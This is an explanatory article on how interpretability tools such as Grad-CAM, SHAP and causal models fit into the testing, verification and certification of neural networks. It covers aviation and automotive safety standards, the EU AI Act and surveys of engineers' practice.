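# Interpretability tools in the testing, verification and certification of neural networks

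## What testing and certification require, and what interpretability tools produce

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets by fitting the function to examples. Interpretability tools show people what a network has learned or what drives its outputs. Some colour the parts of an image that contributed to a decision, some score the input features, and some analyse the network's internal units. Engineers use these tools on networks that must meet safety requirements, such as those in cars, aircraft, medical imaging and factory inspection, and recently on large language models before release.

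Much of the discussion starts from civil aviation, where software rules are old, strict and explicit. They are designed for software that a person wrote line by line.

### Traceability in conventional software

The central standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which both the European and the US authorities accept as a way of complying with their regulations. It requires developers to record how each document and piece of code depends on the others. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe this process in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*. Developers refine high-level requirements into low-level requirements, which are precise enough that a programmer can write the code from them without further information. Each piece of code refers to the requirement it implements, often in a comment above a function that gives an identifier such as REQ_123. Tests refer to requirements in the same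 way.

Tracing between requirements and code reveals any requirement that has no code, probably because somebody forgot to implement it. It also reveals code that meets no requirement and may be superfluous or add a function that nobody wanted. NASA therefore includes the absence of "extra" system behaviours among the things that tracing helps to verify.

Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), this measurement is meant to show that the requirements-based tests are adequate or to supply the data for improving them. If no test reaches a branch of the program, either a test is missing or the branch should not be there.

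### Why trained weights break the chain

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses runway detection as its example. No written specification could describe every way a runway may look in different weather and light and through imperfect sensors. Developers therefore collect a very large number of images and rely on training to complete the specification. The trained network is a long arithmetic expression in which no individual weight implements an individual requirement, so a reviewer can read all of it and still not know whether it contains an unwanted behaviour.

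Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the link is missing because of the nature of the task. If engineers could break runway detection down into low-level requirements, they could program the parts by hand. They use neural networks where such attempts have failed.

Structural coverage also fails to distinguish thorough testing from token testing when the software is a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can yield 100% coverage, because every input passes through the same multiplications and additions.

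Once developers freeze the weights, the neural networks that aviation is considering normally give the same output for the same input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Some accounts still attribute the difficulty to randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) treats neural networks as non-deterministic, which is too strong for these networks. It is more accurate where it quotes CoDANN II, a report on design assurance for neural networks, which describes "the link between requirements and implementation" as statistical.

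Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing low-level requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, and having developers trace those instead. A "domain coverage model" would divide the environment into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and developers would link each training image to the part it represents. They would also record every trial design together with the score it improved on. The SAFECOMP 2019 conference rejected the paper, and one reviewer objected that the links from requirements to data give no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its requirements. The objection is fair, because such records are useful for documenting how a network was developed but don't show what it computes. Vidot and colleagues suggest that explanations could help here, as added evidence that a highly safety-critical algorithm does what its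 designers intended.

### Testing, formal verification and certification

A very small network helps to keep these three terms apart. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and one hidden unit:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The network adds the two inputs and caps the sum at 1. For example, the inputs could come from two smoke detectors, with an alarm that sounds when the output reaches 1.

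Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. A tester might try (0, 0), (0.7, 0.6) and (1, 1), obtain 0, 1 and 1, and find all three correct. This shows only that the network is correct at those three points. A larger random sample would also let the tester estimate how often the network errs under similar conditions.

Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write such a property as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For the alarm, the precondition could be that the readings add up to at least 1, and the postcondition that the output equals 1. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then 1 − x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative, so the maximum is 0 and the output is 1. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs at once. If a property is false, a verification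 tool can return a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

Certification is an authority's acceptance, based on evidence, that a product meets its safety requirements. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) write in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that the manufacturer must demonstrate before deployment that the product behaves correctly with respect to a set of high-level requirements. Tests and proofs both serve as evidence, which the manufacturer may arrange in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Computer scientists, including Kwiatkowska and Zhang, often use "certification" for the proofs themselves, but in the regulatory sense a proof about a network is only part of the evidence.

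Neither testing nor formal proof is sufficient for a large network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that no finite set of tests can establish correctness across a large input space. Proofs can require too much computation. The verification program Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of formal verification at a few thousand neurons. That limit fits exact methods best. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that approximate methods can handle larger networks but sometimes reach no conclusion.

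Verification also requires a formal property to prove. Nobody has a formula for "runway" or "pedestrian", so researchers often prove local robustness, meaning that no change to a given input below a set size alters the network's decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show why this property is useful with a dashboard image in which turning one pixel green changes the classification from red traffic light to green. But a network can be locally robust around an image that it misclassifies.

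When a complete specification exists, engineers may not need an explanation of the network. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, worked with simplified collision-avoidance systems for which a large table gives the correct advice at every point of a grid. They trained networks to reproduce at least 97% of the entries and added a small lookup table with the correct advice for the rest. The combination gives the correct output at every grid point, regardless of how the network works internally, but the check alone guarantees nothing between grid points. Engineers can't check a camera system this way because it has no such table.

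More conventional evidence can also be enough for low-risk functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration and Collins Aerospace agreed on a means of compliance for a compact network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins's initial submission covered the design and intended use, the training data and procedure, and test results. The requirements for more critical functions are less settled. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324, the planned international standard for AI in aviation, as under development.

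### Tools that explain one output

A heatmap colours an image according to how much each region contributed to one output. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, is a widely used method for convolutional networks. These slide small filters across an image, and each filter k produces an activation map Aᵏ, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. To explain the score yᶜ for a class c, such as "cat", Grad-CAM first computes one weight per map:

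$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^k, \qquad g_{ij}^k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The derivative g is the rate at which the class score would change if the activation at position (i, j) rose slightly. Z is the number of positions, so the weight is the average of these rates over the map. The method then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

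Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the image. Without that step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. They usually compute the maps from the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to features such as object parts and its output still preserves position.

The resulting map is coarse. For VGG, a standard image network of the time, it has 14 × 14 cells. Software stretches this grid over the whole picture, so much of the smooth shape an engineer sees comes from interpolation. Selvaraju and colleagues also note that a map can locate the cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Other heatmap methods work at the level of pixels, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers.

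Numerical inputs such as speed, altitude and temperature call for a list of scores, and here SHAP is the best-known method. It rests on Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and divide a joint payoff among the players. In this setting the players are input features. Start from a baseline input, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each step. A feature's contribution depends on which others came before it, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

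$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here n is the number of features, π runs over the possible orderings of the features, P is the set of features that come before feature i in π, and v is the output when the features in the set have their actual values and the others have their baseline values.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that exactly one method in a broad class of additive scores has a particular set of desirable properties, including that the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. This uniqueness has given SHAP some authority, but software rarely computes the exact values. Ten features can already be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Robustness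 and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the original approximations assume independent features and a linear model. The independence assumption fails for features such as an aircraft's speed and altitude.

A counterfactual example is a changed version of an input that gives a different output, usually with as small a change as possible. For the smoke alarm at (1, 1), the nearest one lies just below (0.5, 0.5), because the output falls only when the readings add up to less than 1. Lowering just one reading to 0 is not enough. Counterfactuals are closely related to robustness proofs, because the distance to the nearest one limits how small a change can alter the output. Here (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.71 away from (1, 1), and any smaller change provably leaves the alarm sounding.

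### Tools that describe the network

Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. A program typically starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Alternatively, it searches a collection for the real images that activate the unit most. If the pictures for one unit are full of wheels, the unit probably responds to wheels, though it may respond to other things as well. Selvaraju and colleagues note that synthesised images, unlike heatmaps, depict a model overall and not its prediction for a specific input.

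A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a named property from a network's internal activations. To find out whether a driving network represents rain, an engineer records its activations on many images labelled "rain" or "dry", fits the classifier to part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. If the smoke alarm had a second hidden unit that copied x₁ but had no influence on the output, a probe would read x₁ from that unit perfectly. Engineers also use sparse autoencoders, mainly on language models, to look for such internal features without listing the properties in advance.

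A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the whole model. The two serve different purposes. Vidot and colleagues name four groups who may want an explanation of an aircraft system: designers, authorities, pilots and accident investigators. An investigator has to explain one event, while an authority has to accept a product for its entire operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is specified to work. Local explanations, like tests, cover only the inputs somebody selected. Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention that engineers can use attribution scores to rank features for the model as a whole. But averaging the scores hides rare cases, and a feature that decides one output in a thousand may be the one that matters for safety.

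### Three methods and one small function

The smoke alarm example also shows how much sensible methods can disagree. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a network of this kind to illustrate saturation, where an output has reached its ceiling and small changes in the input no longer affect it.

At the input (1, 1), both detectors report smoke and the output is 1. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, is zero for both inputs because 1 − x₁ − x₂ equals −1, which is in the flat part of the maximum. Removing either input alone, by setting it to 0, doesn't change the output either, since f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1.

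With a baseline of (0, 0), the output starts at 0. Whichever of x₁ and x₂ is added first raises the output to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 0.5.

| Method | What the number measures | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | effect of a very small change | 0 | 0 |
| Removal of one input | effect of losing that input alone | 0 | 0 |
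| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | average effect of adding the input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores differ because the methods measure different things, not because any method has made an arithmetical mistake. An engineer who confuses these measures could wrongly conclude from the zeros that the alarm ignores its detectors, or from the 0.5 that a broken detector would halve the output. Shapley values also depend on the baseline. Both are zero when measured from (0.5, 0.5), where the output is already 1. Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of such a reference input critical and rely largely on knowledge of the subject to make it. Anybody can check the scores against the formula when there are two inputs, but nobody can when there are a million pixels.

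### Faithfulness and shortcuts

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes, which can easily differ from what looks plausible to a person. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region of each Grad-CAM map and compared it with the true position of the object. VGG-16 got the label wrong for 30.4% of images, and the label or the box wrong for 56.5%, so in roughly a quarter of all images the network named the object correctly but the box was off. The network may have relied on the background or on a small part of the object, such as a dog's head. Alternatively, the map may have been too coarse, or the method may have misplaced the evidence. The comparison cannot distinguish these causes, because it measures agreement with a human annotation rather than with the network's computation. For the same reason, a map that sits neatly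 on the object may still be unfaithful.

Engineers mostly hope that the tools will expose shortcuts. A shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, if every training photograph of a runway shows approach lights, a network could learn to detect the lights instead of the runway. Ordinary testing may well miss this, because developers commonly split one labelled collection into training, validation and test sets, so the lights appear in all three. The network then scores well on the test set but fails on runways without lights. A faithful heatmap could reveal the fault from a single image, if somebody looks at it and recognises what it means.

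Whether interpretability tools belong in a safety argument therefore depends on whether they reveal faults that ordinary testing misses. It also depends on whether an explanation that shows no sign of a fault, with the runway highlighted and no unusual scores, justifies more confidence in the network than the test results alone.

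## What safety standards ask explanations to show

Some regulators and standards committees have begun to write down what a manufacturer's explanations should achieve. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its detailed *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person who makes all the decisions. Level 2 systems can select and carry out actions themselves, overseen by a person who can override them.

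EASA describes the concept paper, which is not law, as a first set of usable objectives and intends to base formal rules on it later. Until then, the agency can apply the objectives to individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has already done so for early applications from several manufacturers.

### EASA's nine objectives

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results. The relevant information depends on the audience. Pilots and air traffic controllers need to understand and anticipate the system while they work with it, and EASA treats their needs under human factors. Engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators want a far more detailed view of the model. The reasons EASA lists include finding the model's boundaries, exposing bias, explaining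 poor performance in some part of the input space, and establishing causal relationships between input and output.

Nine objectives serve this technical audience:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs from an explanation |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods that meet those needs |
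| EXP-04 | Design the system to indicate its confidence in its output |
| EXP-05 | Have the system monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain |
| EXP-06 | Have it monitor whether its outputs stay within the performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Have it monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data |
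| EXP-09 | Provide the means to record and retrieve the data that explain the system's behaviour after the event |

Only EXP-01 to EXP-03 lead to interpretability tools such as heatmaps and feature visualisation. EXP-04 to EXP-08 concern confidence estimates and monitors, which can warn that a network is operating in unfamiliar conditions but don't show what it responds to. EXP-09 extends the idea of the flight recorder. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, along with any breakdown in communication between the system and its user. They need the exact inputs to explain the event, and if they also have the frozen weights, they can rerun the network and compute any attribution scores they like.

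### Three purposes and a list of examples

Under EXP-02, EASA names three goals that explanations should support at a minimum. One of them, "strengthening the input-output link", responds to the loss of traceability. A faithful heatmap can show that a detection depended on the runway's edges and markings and not on the sky, but only for one image, whereas tracing in conventional software covers all of the code.

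Another goal is to detect bias that remains in the trained model, and the tools seem best suited to this one. If a heatmap suggests that the model relies on a shortcut, such as the approach lights, the engineers can check that suspicion directly against their training data.

It is much harder to support the claim that a network has no unintended behaviours, because a thousand normal-looking heatmaps are evidence about only those thousand images. Tools that describe the whole network could in principle do better, but only if they revealed everything a unit responds to, which feature visualisation doesn't guarantee. Formal verification can rule out a behaviour only if someone has specified it first.

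For EXP-03, EASA distinguishes methods that explain the trained model from methods that explain one of its outputs. Its examples of model-level methods for convolutional networks are filter visualisations, generative methods and finding the inputs that most activate a unit. For single outputs, it mentions local approximations, activation visualisations and saliency maps. EASA calls this material illustrative because it applies mainly to computer vision, and it expects research to produce better practice.

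None of the nine objectives requires a measurement of faithfulness. An applicant could document Grad-CAM as its chosen method and come close to meeting the wording of EXP-03 without showing that the maps reflect what the network computes. The word "reliable" in EASA's definition gives an authority grounds to ask for such evidence, but the definition does not specify how much is enough.

### Why learning assurance comes first

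EASA addresses the traceability problem mainly through learning assurance, with explanation in a supporting role. Learning assurance covers the planned activities by which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed this idea between July 2020 and May 2021. Their example was a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. They used a W-shaped development process. Conventional development is V-shaped, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. The W adds steps for managing the data, training the model and checking the trained model on separate test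 data. Developers then transfer the model to the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, since the transfer can change its performance. The process ends with an independent check of the data and the learning. One aim of the project was to find gaps in learning assurance that explanation techniques could fill, "if any".

EASA takes a firmer position in the concept paper, where it considers explainability "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. This order makes sense because, if the training data are mislabelled or unrepresentative, a tidy heatmap may make the network seem more reliable than it is. But engineers often need explanations most while the network is still faulty, when there is a shortcut to find. EASA's position therefore suits evidence for an authority better than debugging. EASA also expects explanation methods to support the objectives of learning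 assurance, and acknowledges that the W-shaped process may leave the inner design of a neural network insufficiently transparent.

A network may still be acceptable if applicants can't fully explain it. EASA's framework includes risk mitigation for cases in which they can't fully open the "AI black box", and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA then expects additional safety measures.

Even a good explanation does not make neural networks acceptable for the most critical functions. Aviation assurance levels run down from A, which covers items whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples, only if the machine-learning part contains no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, the limit is level D. EASA's reasons include limited operating experience and the fact that ways of meeting some objectives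 at the highest levels are not yet available.

### Where the aviation rules stand

In late 2026 the European rules are still proposals and the industry standard is still a draft. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, with supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA opened it to comments for three months, and its responses were still pending in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations, EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

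EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. mefby's blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the same division between explanations for developers and explanations for users. The explanations for developers may matter more at Level 3, because there may be no pilot to notice a strange output.

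EUROCAE and SAE International are writing the industry standard together, so it has two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from August 2025, reported about 1,800 comments from one ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that target, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

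The draft of August 2025 covered only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, up to level C, and excluded human factors. The slides treat safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error. On that view, an explanation matters mainly when it helps engineers reach a threshold or find out why they missed it. EASA's goals under EXP-02 are broader, since a network can meet its threshold on the available data and still have a residual bias.

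The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to work from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap requires applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. The "or" matters because oversight doesn't necessarily require insight into the network. Britain has partly adopted EASA's approach. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* cites EASA's building blocks, including explainability, and finds that existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning.

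### What the standards for road vehicles require

Several documents cover safety in the car industry. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, while ISO 21448 deals with those that arise without a malfunction because the intended function is inadequate in some situation, such as when a camera system can't cope with low sun. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for such triggering conditions and reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios.

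ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes it as covering safety throughout the AI development and deployment life cycle. AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, sets out six stages for assuring the safety of a machine-learning component, from defining the scope of the safety argument to deployment.

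*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examined all four documents for requirements that call for an explanation. ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as a safety-related property. Its most important provision for explanations is a cause-and-effect chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency in the AI component, which causes an error that can spread through the system to the vehicle's behaviour. For example, glare from a low sun may meet a network that saw little glare in training. The network misses a pedestrian, so the planning software treats the road as empty and the car doesn't brake. The standard requires developers to identify the faults, insufficiencies and errors in such chains. Among the available techniques, it mentions counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a graph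 with probabilities.

A heatmap of the missed pedestrian would cover only a small part of this chain. It might show that the network responded to the bright area around the sun, but it wouldn't show how the error reached the brakes or how often glare has this effect.

### A rubric for choosing explanation methods

Priyadershi and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA developed a scoring scheme based on this mismatch. They derived 19 criteria from the four documents and assigned them to seven stages of the life cycle: hazard identification (four criteria), safety requirements (two), data management (three), model development (one), verification (two), runtime monitoring (three) and incident investigation (four).

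They then compared six classes of method. SHAP, Grad-CAM and counterfactual explanations appeared in the image and tabular examples in the previous section. Two more classes, causal tracing and structural causal models, are causal methods. A structural causal model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with equations for how each variable responds to its causes. The last class is chain-of-causation traces, short texts that some driving models produce with each decision and that name an action, a target and a reason.

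For every pair of method and criterion, Priyadershi and colleagues ask whether the method's type of output could satisfy the criterion in principle. A method receives 2 points if it can, 1 if it can in part and 0 if it can't. At each stage they compare the best causal method with the best of the others:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_{m \in K} \sigma(m) - \max_{m \in N} \sigma(m)}{2|C|}$$

Here σ(m) is the number of points method m earns at the stage, K is the set of two causal methods, N is the set of four other methods, and |C| is the number of criteria. The denominator is the highest possible score. If Δ is at least 30%, they call causal methods necessary for that stage.

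Hazard identification shows how the rule works. Its four criteria are a directed chain from the input condition to the hazardous behaviour, a quantified effect, control of confounding (a common cause that makes two things appear causally related), and a list of triggering conditions. A structural causal model scores 2 points on each, for a total of 8. Counterfactual explanations have the next-highest total, 3. They score only 1 point for the directed chain, for example, because each counterfactual shows one path. The gap is therefore (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%.

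Data management and incident investigation also pass the threshold, each with a gap of 50%. At the other four stages the causal methods have no advantage. Over all 19 criteria the results are as follows, with the points added up from the verdicts:

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
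| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

Priyadershi and colleagues consider SHAP admissible for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM for verification only. Their literature survey suggests that engineers use both methods mostly to develop and verify models, so current practice is closer to the rubric than the totals suggest. Practice conflicts with the rubric when someone offers a ranked list of features as evidence of a hazard's cause.

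### How much depends on the word "causal"

The rubric is based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three rungs. Association concerns what goes together, such as whether large steering errors are more common in bright scenes. Intervention concerns the effect of changing something, such as whether the error grows when an engineer brightens the scene. Counterfactuals concern how a particular event would have gone under different conditions, such as whether the car would have stayed on course yesterday if the scene had been darker. Knowing only associations isn't enough to answer the other two kinds of question.

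Priyadershi and colleagues take "causal" evidence in the standards to mean evidence about interventions or counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. Engineers also use the word for a well-reasoned account of how something happened, which a safety analysis can supply without a fitted causal graph. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria more neutral between methods.

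They describe five of the 19 criteria as interpretations of the clauses rather than close paraphrases, including two of the four for hazard identification and two of the three for data management. The criterion on confounding generalises from an advantage that ISO/PAS 8800 attributes to Bayesian networks, which the standard lists as one possible technique, so it is unsurprising that a closely related method scores well on it.

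They tested whether the verdicts were stable by raising or lowering one score at a time by one step. In the worst case, the gaps shrink to 50%, 37.5% and 33%, so all three stages stay above the threshold. The test doesn't cover a weaker reading of "causal", which would change several scores together.

Classifying SHAP as purely associational is also questionable. The baseline version described in the previous section sets features to chosen values and recomputes the output. This intervenes on the network's inputs, though not on the road or the weather, and can answer some causal questions about the network. SHAP still produces no chain from a triggering condition to the vehicle's behaviour, so the objection weakens the theory more than it changes SHAP's assessment on that criterion.

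A more practical difficulty is that the rubric scores each method alone, whereas the standards require the whole assurance case to contain the chain. An engineer could suspect glare after looking at a heatmap, confirm it by adding glare to test images, and trace the error through the vehicle's logs to the brakes. Together these steps can document a chain that none of the tools produces by itself.

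### The causal model on real driving clips

The rubric rates the type of output, not whether it is correct. A causal graph with every arrow pointing the wrong way would still receive full marks for containing a directed chain. Priyadershi and colleagues say so and treat their scores as a necessary condition only. They also tried three of the methods on a driving model, and the results show how far an output of the right type can be from correct.

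The driving model takes in what the vehicle sees and produces a planned trajectory and a chain-of-causation text. The study ran it on 1,996 real driving clips, both clean and with seven disturbances (brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor) at several strengths, which gave 79,840 rows of data. The study then fitted a structural causal model to see which disturbances changed the trajectory.

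The fitted graph connected brightness, darkness and noise to the trajectory, but not fog, motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips, without a causal graph, showed effects for all seven disturbances. When Priyadershi and colleagues relaxed the statistical threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, fog also appeared in the graph, but the other three were still missing even at 0.10. They attribute this to the statistical test having too little power, because the data for those disturbances were mostly zeros.

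This kind of error is dangerous in a safety argument because an engineer who trusted the graph would conclude that rain doesn't affect the planned trajectory and might leave rain out of further testing. The method with the highest score in the rubric would have supported a false conclusion that a much simpler comparison could have prevented.

In one clip, all three methods missed the cause. The vehicle was approaching a stop signal at low speed in an artificially brightened scene, and its planned trajectory deviated by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the features. The anomaly that the causal model had learned to detect pointed to a later symptom, not the brightness. The text explanation didn't change, but Priyadershi and colleagues had selected the clip from cases with unchanged text. In a broader sample of 19,461 disturbed rows with large deviations, some part of the text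 changed in 48.4%, so an engineer who relied on changes in the text as an alarm would have missed about half of these deviations.

SHAP placed the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases in which the text stayed the same. This result is weak, but the trial was not a strong test of SHAP, because the scores explained a statistical model of trajectory deviation that accounted for only about 12% of the variation in new data. Attempts to learn the root cause from later signals did no better than always naming the most common cause (30.4% correct against 30.8%).

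Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that SHAP and similar methods can still help to screen for possible triggers, as long as nobody presents the result as the main causal evidence, which seems right. Their rubric is useful for checking whether a piece of evidence is the kind a safety claim needs, but they assigned the scores themselves and plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring. The rubric doesn't justify preferring a causal model whose arrows nobody has checked by experiment.

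### The EU AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and sets requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, which includes the ability to interpret the output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Neither article prescribes an interpretability tool or a test of faithfulness. The requirements reach aircraft through EASA's rules, because Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases (EASA, 2026). The requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later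 than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that new rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026.

Guidance on medical devices puts more emphasis on what users need to know. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They recommend that manufacturers communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations and, when available, its logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles without being able to explain how the network reaches a result. Doctors would then have to rely on evidence of how well the device performs, including how well doctors perform when using it.

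## What engineers report: interviews and surveys

The standards mostly leave the choice of explanation method to the manufacturer. Researchers have used interviews and surveys to find out which methods engineers choose, why they choose them and what obstacles they face. These studies record what people remember and believe, so they can't show whether a tool found a real fault. Checking that requires knowing independently what is wrong with the network.

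### Who took part

Most participants in these studies are data scientists or researchers, and it is unclear how many have ever had to get a product certified.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, believed theirs was the first study of how organisations use explanations of deployed models. They interviewed about 20 data scientists in technology and finance who didn't yet use explanation tools, and about 30 people from some 20 organisations about the explanations their organisations had used. Roughly half of these 30 were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were executives and professors.

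Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. Twenty-nine worked in academia, nine in industry and one at a standards organisation. Eighteen used inherently interpretable models, such as short decision trees, whose decision logic a person can follow directly. Nine of these used no other kind of explanation. The other 34 respondents applied explanation methods to models that are not readable in this way, and the survey results below are about them.

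In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked how developers test, debug and repair networks. Their sign-up survey drew 228 responses, many of them invalid, and they had interviewed only four people when they published. All four were academic researchers, and one also had industry experience.

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) has the sample closest to certification. Between January and March 2024, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from German-speaking countries who knew about both AI certification and explainable AI (XAI) methods. They found the participants through their own professional networks. The paper omits most details of the participants' backgrounds to protect their anonymity, so readers can't tell how many worked on cars, aircraft or medical devices.

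In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), AI practitioners thought aloud while working on explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a Daimler Truck safety feature that EU vehicle rules require. The analysis of these sessions was still under way when the study design was published.

### What engineers use the tools for

Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly went to the engineers who built the model and seldom to the people it affected. The engineers used the explanations for debugging and sanity checks before deployment. Attribution methods were by far the most common, and among these, Shapley values were used most. None of the interviewees had deployed global explanations, though some studied them in research.

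One of the companies analysed video of drivers' faces, and its experience shows why local explanations are hard to scale up. Its engineers used heatmaps to check that a smile detector responded to the mouth. On very small datasets, they could work out when and why the detector reported smiles that weren't there. They could also judge a sequence of heatmaps for one video, but they found no useful way to combine the maps from 100 million frames. A pixel-by-pixel average means little when the mouth is in a different place in each frame. The company considered using software to group similar heatmaps, but people would still have had to work out what each group showed.

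The same engineers found that a detector for raised cheeks focused on the mouth. This looked like a shortcut, probably learned because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Test images of raised cheeks without a smile could have shown whether this caused errors, but the interview contains only the company's account.

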